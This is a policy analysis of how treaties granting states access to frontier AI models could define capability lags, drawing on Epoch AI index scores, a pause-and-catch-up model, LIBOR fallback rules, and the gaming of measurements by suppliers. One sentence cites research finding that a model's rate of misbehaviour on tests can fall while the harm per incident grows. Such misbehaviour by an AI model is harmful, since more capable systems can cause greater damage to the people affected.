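Recalculating the index can shift these results by about a point. With the scores from Epoch AI's May table, the two September gaps are 11.1 and 9.3 instead of 10.8 and 8.5. Some models' scores changed more, such as GPT-5.5 Pro's, which rose from 159.35 in May to 161.71 in September. Even when progress is steady, releases are uneven. For a new frontier model on 3 September, Epoch AI's trend implied a score between about 162 and 171 with 90% confidence, a range wider than the 7.5-point lag.

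The autumn releases would have left a recipient further behind. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, as Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. On that day, a six-month clause covered models released by 17 May, and the best of these in Epoch AI's table was GPT-5.5 Pro. Even GPT-6 Astra, which the clause does not cover until March 2027, was no longer close to the frontier. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and GPT-6 Astra about 57. The frontier had advanced by about 8 points in just over two months.

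### Six months in working time

METR's early estimate was that the length of task a model can complete doubles about every seven months, while later estimates are closer to four. The recipient's share of the frontier's task length after a lag of six months is:

2^(−6 ÷ doubling time in months)

Under a six-month lag, the recipient's model can handle tasks 55% as long as the reference model can if task length doubles every seven months, and 35% as long if it doubles every four. If the reference model can complete 16-hour tasks half the time, the recipient's model can do the same for tasks of about 9 hours in the first case and less than 6 in the second. The same clause therefore provides a model that can manage a full working day's task only at the slower rate of progress.

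If the pace doubled again, with task length doubling every two months, the recipient's model would fall to an eighth of the frontier's task length, or 2 hours. A clause that fixed the ratio at one quarter would prevent that fall by letting the calendar lag vary, from 14 months at the seven-month doubling time to 4 months at the two-month one.

### Catch-up time during a pause

Progress could stop completely by agreement. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported and US President Donald Trump opposed. A pause would freeze the capability gap, but Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that it would not freeze the supplier's security.

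Gan, an economist, models a leader and a follower that both pause frontier development. Before the pause, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning whatever it learns from the leader's work. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it brings large gains while the gap is wide and almost nothing near the end. If the leader halts and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, then:

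catch-up time = (1 ÷ δ) × ln(1 + δG ÷ a)

Here G is the capability gap, δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and a is the follower's monthly progress from its own research.

A follower 7.5 index points behind a leader that gains 15 points a year has a calendar lag of six months and must gain 1.25 points a month to keep pace. Suppose 1 point of that monthly gain comes from diffusion (δ = 0.133) and 0.25 from the follower's own research. If the leader halts, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, twice its calendar lag, because the gain from diffusion shrinks as the gap narrows.

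Now suppose both sides pause but keep installing chips. The gap stays at 7.5 points. If the follower's research capacity doubles in the first year and it then secretly resumes, it gains 0.5 points a month from its own research and catches up in about 8 months. If its capacity doubles again before it resumes, catching up takes about 5 months.

Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up during the catch-up itself, gives similar figures:

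| Months into the pause | Capability gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 6 months | 12.0 months |
| 6 | Unchanged | 12 months | 10.3 months |
| 12 | Unchanged | 18 months | 8.6 months |
| 18 | Unchanged | 24 months | 7.1 months |
| 24 | Unchanged | 30 months | 5.7 months |

While the leader makes no progress, the calendar lag grows by a month every month. Two years after the leader stops, the follower is two and a half years behind by the calendar, even though it is less than six months from the frontier.

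If inspectors need ten months to discover that the follower has resumed, they are fast enough at the start of the pause, when catching up takes twelve months, but too slow a year later. Faster inspection costs more, and Gan estimates when the cost would exceed what the two countries gain from cooperating. In the main example, that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start.

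### What the model assumes

Gan describes the numbers as illustrative. The six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements of any country. Fitting the model to these two figures gives 81% as the share of the follower's initial progress that comes from diffusion. If more of that progress came from the follower's own research, catch-up would be faster. A follower that was six months behind when the pause began, but had the leader's compute and no need for diffusion, would catch up in 4.4 months.

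In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, or quadruples each year, which is slightly slower than the fivefold growth assumed above for the largest training runs. Quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research. If compute doubles every three months instead, the agreement can last 10.9 months rather than 18.9. The result depends entirely on how fast the follower's compute grows, so freezing the follower's stock of chips as well as its models would remove this time limit.

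The dates of 18.9 and 31.8 months are much less reliable than the fall in catch-up time. They depend on invented values for what each country gains from cooperation, cheating and control over AI. They also depend on the assumption that the leader loses decisively once the follower passes the frozen frontier. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36-month pause is overtaken but still reaches the final level of capability first, so a government that cared only about who finishes first would have less reason to fear a breakout.

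### A recipient that might resume development

Unlike Gan's follower, a recipient state has promised not to develop frontier models at all. Its catch-up time depends on how much research capacity it keeps. If it dissolves its research teams, its own progress falls towards zero, and diffusion alone never fully closes the gap. In the index-point example, cutting its own research from 0.25 to 0.01 points a month raises the catch-up time from 12 months to almost three years.

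During a standstill, a recipient that keeps its researchers and builds large data centres improves its position without breaching the agreement. A recipient that holds the supplied model's weights needs chips to run the model, and many of the same chips can train a new one. Each new data centre therefore shortens the time it would need to return to the frontier. This would strengthen its position in negotiations, and it could better survive the supplier's withdrawal. A supplier that sees the recipient as a possible rival would want to count its chips, because the lag measured under the clause would not change.

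The supplied model may also shorten the catch-up time, because the recipient could use it to assist research and could train its own models on its outputs (distillation). In Gan's terms, this would increase both the follower's own research and the rate of diffusion. Gan finds that halving diffusion adds about three months to a twelve-month catch-up time, so faster diffusion could plausibly cut a few months. A larger minimum lag would limit this effect but not the growth of the recipient's data centres.

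If only the supplier pauses, a clause that sets a capability gap can leave the recipient with a worse model than it could download. In Gan's model, a rival six months behind passes a halted leader after about a year. Suppose the access agreement requires a gap of at least 7.5 points below the supplier's best model. In May 2026 open-weight models were on average about 8 points behind the frontier, so they would need to gain only half a point to match the best model the recipient was allowed. After that, the recipient would do better to download one. A calendar clause would give the recipient the halted frontier model after six months, though rivals would eventually overtake that too.

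### Usefulness, rivalry and security

A maximum lag in months best serves a recipient that mainly wants a useful tool. If progress doubles in speed, the recipient's capability gap to the frontier doubles, but its own model also improves twice as fast, so it has a better tool than it would have had at the old pace. If progress stops, it catches up with the frontier once the lag has passed. But for a recipient to whom longer and harder tasks are always worth more, such as the engineer who wants an agent to work alone for as long as possible, a maximum gap in points or a fixed ratio of time horizons is safer while progress is fast.

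A recipient that wants useful models should resist a minimum lag in months, because it withholds new models that are cheaper but no more capable than those the recipient may already use. GPT-6.2 Sol scores about the same as GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Mynavi News, and costs $1.01 per task instead of $6.24. Under a six-month minimum, the recipient would get Astra in March 2027 but have to wait until May for Sol. A minimum gap in points would allow both at the same time.

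Rivalry is about relative position, so both sides of a rivalry should want the lag defined as a gap in index points, though one wants a maximum gap and the other a minimum. Waiting will not close that gap. Fogelson and colleagues show that on a scale without an upper limit, a developer whose compute grows more slowly than its rival's catches up only if scores rise more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Index points rise with the logarithm itself, which is much faster. A party that fears the other side's ability to build its own frontier model needs to watch catch-up time instead, by tracking the other side's chips, researchers and access to training methods.

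A supplier concerned with security has good reason to set its minimum lag in months, because testing a model and fixing the weaknesses found take time. In Gan's model, safety knowledge accumulates by the month, however fast capability grows, and a year of it reduces the danger of any given model to about 36% of what it was. If the same rate applied to a supplied model, six months would reduce the danger to about 60%. If progress doubled in speed, a minimum gap of 7.5 points would provide three months of work and reduce the danger only to 77%. A gap set in points would therefore give the supplier the least time to prepare when new capabilities were arriving fastest, though the exact percentages, like the rest of the calibration, are illustrative.

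When the danger lies in the supplied model's own abilities, the supplier needs a fixed cap on dangerous capabilities as well as a lag in months. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a model's rate of misbehaviour on a test can fall while the harm from each incident grows, because a more capable model can do more damage. If each year the rate halves and the harm per incident triples, the expected harm rises by half each year, and a six-month lag only postpones that rise.

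## Combining measures and drafting the fallback rules

A calendar lag lets the capability gap grow when progress speeds up, and a fixed capability gap can withhold the best model indefinitely when progress stops. A clause can limit these problems by using one measure by default and others as limits on it. For example, it could guarantee the recipient the best model released at least six months ago, or a newer one if that model is more than 10 index points behind the frontier, but never one less than three months old.

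A treaty text could settle the parts in this order:

1. Main measure: "The supplier shall give the recipient access to every model that its developers released at least six months ago."
2. Limit on the gap: "If the best of these models scores more than 10 points below the reference model, the supplier shall also give access to newer models, oldest first, until one is within 10 points."
3. Limit on the time: "The supplier need not give access to any model released less than three months ago."
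4. Priority: "If paragraphs 2 and 3 conflict, paragraph 3 prevails, and the supplier shall give access to every model that is at least three months old."
5. Measuring body: "A joint panel shall publish the scores within 30 days of each new reference model's release."
6. Review date: "The parties shall review these numbers every year, and within 60 days if the frontier gains more than 20 points in twelve months. The old numbers apply until the parties agree on new ones."
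7. Failed measure: "If the index fails, its named successor applies. Paragraph 1 applies throughout."

"Need not" in paragraph 3 keeps this a maximum lag, so developers may still sell newer models in the recipient's country.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so 10 points is half the gap between them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. By that measure, a model 10 points behind another can handle tasks about a quarter as long.

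### Which limit governs

If the frontier gains r points a year, it takes 120 ÷ r months to gain 10 points. With the time limit taking priority, the recipient's delay is:

delay in months = max(3, min(6, 120 ÷ r))

| Points gained per year | Gap after six months | Months to gain 10 points | Delay under the clause | Gap under the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.5 | 8 | 6 months | 7.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 6 | 6 months | 10 |
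| 30 | 15 | 4 | 4 months | 10 |
| 40 | 20 | 3 | 3 months | 10 |
| 60 | 30 | 2 | 3 months | 15 |

If the frontier advances 15 points a year, roughly the recent pace, the calendar measure sets the delay and the gap limit has no effect. At 30 points a year, the gap limit cuts the delay to four months. METR found that progress in Anthropic's models had sped up, and the whole frontier would advance at about 30 points a year if it sped up as much.

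If capability rises by 60 points a year, the two limits conflict. The 10-point limit allows a delay of only two months, but the supplier may wait three, which leaves the recipient 15 points behind. Without a priority rule, each party could cite the paragraph that favours it.

Letting the time limit prevail suits a supplier that needs three months to test a model and fix its weaknesses, while a recipient that fears falling behind a rival is better served by the gap limit. The parties could also let the time limit prevail only for models that exceed an agreed cap on dangerous capabilities. The supplier would then need a safety reason for the extra month.

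Because releases come in jumps, the gap limit can also matter at an ordinary pace. Applying the clause to Epoch AI's September data, with Astra's later score added, gives three cases:

| Date | New frontier model | Gap under six months alone | Model supplied early | Time gained | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 13.9 | o1-mini | 85 days | 6.0 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 11.4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 25 days | 8.7 |
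| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 10.8 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 2 days | 8.5 |

If OpenAI had released o1 six days earlier, no model at least three months old would have been within 10 points of it, so the limits would have conflicted even though progress was far slower than 60 points a year. In the September case, the recipient would have gained nothing in practice, because GPT-5.4 Pro would have turned six months old before the panel could score Astra.

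None of these gaps is far above 10 points, and the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's current method normally produces 4,000 plausible sets of scores, each covering all the models. The probability that the gap exceeds 10 points can be estimated as the share of sets in which the reference model leads the supplied model by more than 10. The clause could apply the limit when that probability passes 50%, which treats the parties equally, or 90%, which favours the supplier.

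### What happened when LIBOR ended

Parties to financial contracts have already had to replace a number those contracts depended on. LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a family of interest rates that banks and companies used to calculate payments on loans and derivatives. Many contracts ran past its end date. Their fallback rules had to specify what counted as the end, who declared it, what replaced the rate, and how to link the old and new values.

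The law firm Paul Hastings explains that a trigger should be an objective, observable event. For derivatives, the main rules came from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body. Skadden (2020), another law firm, describes two kinds of trigger in these rules. The first is a specified event that makes a rate unavailable, such as an announcement by its administrator. The second is a supervisor's finding that LIBOR no longer represents its market. According to DenizBank, the fallback applied after such a finding even if LIBOR was still being published.

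The declaration came from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervised LIBOR's administrator. Most of the banks contributing to each rate had given notice that they would leave. On 5 March 2021, the FCA (2021) announced that all 35 rates would end or stop being representative. Clifford Chance's *UK FCA announcement on cessation and loss of representativeness* (2021) explains that this statement also fixed the adjustment between old and new rates, long before the last rates ended.

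For dollar contracts, the replacement was the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), compounded over the payment period. LIBOR included a charge for credit risk that SOFR lacks, so a plain swap would have moved money from one party to the other. ISDA therefore added a fixed spread:

fallback rate = compounded SOFR + median of (LIBOR − compounded SOFR) over five years

If the median difference was 0.25 percentage points and compounded SOFR is now 4%, the contract uses 4.25%. The five-year period used to calculate the median ended at the trigger, according to Mondaq's *Implementation date for ISDA IBOR Fallbacks Protocol approaches*, so later market movements could not change the spread.

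The replacement could fail too. For sterling contracts, ISDA (2020) names a further rate to use, along with the last published spread, if the first fallback ends. Older American mortgages were much less precise. *ARM Fallback Language*, from the Alternative Reference Rates Committee (ARRC), notes that they let the lender choose a new index but gave little guidance on how. The Federal Reserve convened ARRC to manage the transition. ARRC's proposals later fed into federal legislation, according to its *Fallback Contract Language*, but countries with a badly drafted treaty have no legislature above them to repair it.

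### When a capability index fails

An agreement that uses the ECI needs similar triggers, for example:

| Failure | Observable event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher stops | It announces the end, or publishes no edition for 90 days | The successor index applies |
| The index cannot score the frontier | The reference model has no score 60 days after release | The panel orders more tests, then the successor applies |
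| The method changes | The publisher announces a new method or scale | The old version applies until the panel has joined the two |
| The publisher loses independence | A party or its developer buys it, or provides over 20% of its income | The successor index applies |

An index can become unrepresentative, as LIBOR did, while still being published on schedule. For example, Epoch AI scores a model only if at least four of its benchmark results fall between 10% and 90%, so a frontier model that passes nearly everything could have no score.

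The ECI's method has changed since Ho and colleagues described it. Epoch AI now estimates a range of plausible values for each model and sets the scale by fixing the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It may revisit those two scores. If it moved GPT-5 to 170 and left Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, every gap in points would double, and a 10-point limit would allow only half the capability gap it allowed before.

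The prediction site Manifold has a fallback for this problem in its market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* The person who settles the market may adjust the scores "as deemed appropriate" or call the result ambiguous. A treaty cannot leave that much to one person's judgment, least of all if a party to the treaty appoints them.

Loss of independence is harder to define. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the ECI and had researchers among its authors, although Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product over which Epoch AI has full rights. Google DeepMind also commissioned a report on AI in 2030, according to the *Epoch impact report 2025*. These ties don't show bias, but if Google's models were among those supplied, the recipient would want an agreed limit on such funding. A number such as 20% of income is easier to apply than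 a general test of independence.

### Who declares the failure, and what comes next

No regulator supervises capability indices as the FCA supervised LIBOR. If either party could declare alone that an index had failed, it would do so when the scores became inconvenient. A joint panel with a neutral chair could decide within 30 days whether the index had failed, using only the agreed triggers.

The FCA also had powers to compel LIBOR's administrator to continue publishing. The parties cannot count on such powers over a private publisher, so they should sign a contract with it that requires six months' notice and gives them the right to keep using its data and code.

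British regulators considered a temporary "synthetic" LIBOR for old contracts, as Mondaq's *FCA announces dates for LIBOR cessation* reported. The last edition of a discontinued capability index could be a similar stand-in, but only briefly, because it still ranks existing models but cannot score new ones.

ARRC's *Syndicated Loan Fallback Language* offered lenders two ways to choose the replacement. A "hardwired" contract lists replacements in order, and the borrower and the lenders' agent choose one themselves only if the earlier options fail. Under an "amendment" contract, the parties negotiate a replacement when they need one.

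Negotiating later is dangerous in an access agreement because, when progress is fast, the supplier benefits from losing the gap limit and so has a reason to delay the talks. A hardwired list could start with another organisation running the same index, then name a different index, and then let the panel's chair choose. If none of these produced a score within 90 days, the six-month delay could fall to four months until one did, which would give the supplier a reason to help find a replacement.

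Epoch AI's code is public, and outsiders have already built on it. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, for example, replaces the single score with scores for four skills. The new benchmark results are harder to replace than the code. A developer's private index would be a poor substitute. Anthropic's, for example, relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones.

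### Joining two indices

Adding a spread was enough for LIBOR because both rates were percentages. Two capability indices may use units of different sizes, so the parties also have to stretch one scale to fit the other. Four models that CAISI tested this spring also have ECI scores. This example matches the two scales at GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and then converts the other two models:

| Model | CAISI score | ECI | ECI predicted from CAISI score |
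|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | 158.7 | 158.7 (matched) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | 155.0 | 153.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 149.2 | 150.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 149.3 | 149.3 (matched) |

The conversion misses by about one point, which is good given that the two organisations use different tests. One ECI point equals about 55 CAISI points, so the limit of 10 ECI points becomes 547 CAISI points. Fitting a least-squares line through all four models gives a limit of 511. The parties could dispute which method to use, because the two limits differ by about 0.7 ECI points, enough to change the result when the gap is just under 10 ECI points.

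The agreement should therefore name the formula and use every model that both indices have scored. It should also follow LIBOR in using only scores from before the trigger, so that nobody can tune a model to shift the conversion. Five years of data would be too much in a field this young, but twelve months might be enough. Publishing both indices side by side from the start would give the parties a conversion before they need it.

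### Choosing the measuring body

| Body | Access to models | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Often good, including tests without outer safeguards | Answers to one government | Falls on that government |
| Independent evaluator | Mostly released models | Depends on its funders and contracts | Fees or grants |
| Joint panel | Whatever the agreement guarantees | Both parties appoint members | Staff and testing, shared by the parties |

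Government institutes have the best record on access, but they depend on the developers' cooperation. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards, but Britain's AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The agreement should give the measuring body the right to test the exact version that users will get.

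CAISI would have a conflict of interest if the United States were the supplier, because it would be judging its own government's compliance. Its parent agency, NIST, describes it as a key element in efforts "to secure and advance American leadership in AI". An institute in a recipient country would have the opposite conflict.

Independent evaluators have less access to restricted models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out, for example, that nobody outside Anthropic could independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it publicly. Independent evaluations are affordable, though. Epoch AI raised over ten million dollars in 2025 for all its work. According to ARC Prize, testing Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000 on the Standard harness and $19,000 on the Provider Adapter. If each of the 41 benchmarks in the ECI cost $26,000 per model, running all of them on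 one model would cost about $1.1 million. That estimate is probably far too high, since some tests cost very little, but even $1.1 million would be a modest price for settling a state's access to frontier AI.

CAISI and AISI showed with Kimi K3 that two governments can test a model together. But that model came from a third country, and parties to an access agreement would disagree more often.

The best arrangement is probably a joint panel that writes the rules and hires an independent evaluator to apply them. ISDA divided the work in much the same way. It settled the method through public consultations, then chose Bloomberg by tender to calculate the adjustments, according to Bloomberg's *IBOR Fallback Rate Adjustments Rule Book* (2024).

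### What the parties must disclose

Even a neutral tester can measure the wrong thing. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it ran a compressed version of the model because Z.ai itself seemed to serve that version to users. It disclosed this choice, along with the prompts, the hosting and the state of the safeguards. An access agreement should require at least as much:

- From the supplier: the version and release date of each model, its compression, reasoning settings, token limits, tools and safeguards, and any use of the index's tests in training.
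- From the recipient: its hardware and settings if it runs the model itself, because poor hosting could lower the supplied model's score and trigger the gap limit.
- From both: all payments to the evaluator, and all test results they hold, including those they would rather not publish.

The rules also have to cover refusals. Artificial Analysis recorded Claude Fable 5 falling back to Claude Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. Other evaluators, using the API, could either use the same fallback or count a refusal as a failure. The panel should score the supplied model as the recipient will get it, with its refusals and fallbacks, and the reference model as the supplier's own customers get it.

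### Disputed scores

Launch-day figures are a poor basis for legal duties. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed several of GPT-6 Astra's published results within about a day of announcing the model, raising some of them. An agreement should count only dated scores that the measuring body has checked.

A party could have 14 days to object to a score, and could object only if a different score would change which model is due. The evaluator should start by reproducing a result that nobody disputes. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2 and matched the developer's results on two benchmarks, which helped rule out errors in its set-up. The evaluator would then run the disputed tests three times with fixed settings and observers from both sides present. The median score would be final. At ARC-AGI-3's higher price, three runs would cost $78,000.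 Making the losing party pay would discourage weak objections.

The rule for access during a retest matters as much as the retest itself. At 30 points a year, the gap limit gives the recipient a model two months earlier. If the recipient has to wait for the result, a two-month dispute cancels that benefit, so the supplier has a reason to dispute every score. But a supplier that hands over the weights immediately cannot take them back if it wins the dispute.

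The original score should therefore apply during the dispute, but only to access over a network, which the supplier can end if the retest supports its position. Any handover of weights would wait until the dispute is resolved. The retest should have a deadline, such as 30 days, and if it isn't finished by then, the original score becomes final.

### Gaming the combined clause

With two limits, a party can try to choose which one applies. In April 2026, a supplier that hid 1.4 points of the 11.4-point gap would have kept Gemini 3 Pro from the recipient for another 25 days. In December 2024, hiding 3.9 points would have delayed o1-mini by 85 days. Small manipulations can help the supplier when the gap is near the limit, but the six-month rule caps the delay, which a gap limit alone would not do, because the recipient gets every released model at six months whatever its score.

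The recipient has the opposite incentive. At 15 points a year, it would have to make the supplied model look 2.5 points worse than it is to trigger the gap limit.

A supplier could also release a decoy, a small model trained to do well on the index's tests, then offer it when the gap limit applies and claim to be within 10 points. The clause should require the supplier to provide every model released up to that date, and the panel should exclude models that do much worse on private tests than on public ones.

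A supplier could more simply block the measurement by denying testers access to its newest model. That model would then have no score, and the gap limit could not be applied. The agreement should treat an unscored model as more than 10 points ahead whenever the supplier is responsible for the missing score. The recipient would then get every model that is at least three months old. This rule does not help with models the supplier never releases, which still need a clock that starts when anyone outside the supplier first gets access.

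### The case for a simpler clause

A plain six-month clause needs no index, panel or retests, and at today's pace it usually provides the same model as a clause that uses them. Every extra rule gives a reluctant supplier something to dispute. A small state may have no staff who can contest a score, so a right that depends on a score could be of little use to it. ARRC faced a similar problem with mortgages and, according to Paul Hastings, recognised that consumers needed plainer contract language.

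A recipient in that position might do better to bargain for a shorter delay. A plain four-month clause leaves it 10 points behind at 30 points a year, the same as the combined clause, and only 5 points behind at 15 points a year. At 60 points a year, the gap is 20 points, compared with 15 under the combined clause. The supplier would probably want something in return, since at the current pace it would give up two months of its lead.

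The combined clause is worth its cost to a recipient that fears very fast progress and can pay its share of the testing. If capability rose by 60 points a year, a plain six-month clause would leave the recipient 30 points behind, just when the supplier had the least reason to renegotiate. But the calendar rule has to work on its own, so that if the panel deadlocks or the index fails, the recipient should still be able to read a release announcement, count six months and claim the model.

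### A checklist for judging a draft

A negotiator should be able to answer these questions from the text alone:

1. Does each number set a maximum lag or a minimum lag?
2. Which developers' models can be the reference model, and do unreleased models count?
3. Which event starts the clock, and can both parties see it?
4. Does the recipient get every eligible model, with the same settings, tools and usage limits as the supplier's own customers?
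5. Which model would the clause have delivered on past release dates, and which would it deliver if progress doubled, quadrupled or stopped?
6. If two limits conflict, which prevails?
7. Would the guaranteed model be better than the best one anyone can download?
8. Who measures the gap, who pays them, and what happens if the supplier denies them access?
9. How large is the measurement error compared with the limit?
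10. Which events end the use of an index, who declares them, and what is the successor?
11. Does the text give the formula for joining the old and new scores?
12. Which model does the recipient have while a dispute is running, and when does the dispute end?
13. When do the parties review the numbers, and what applies if they cannot agree?
14. What is the cheapest way for each party to change the measured lag without changing the real one?
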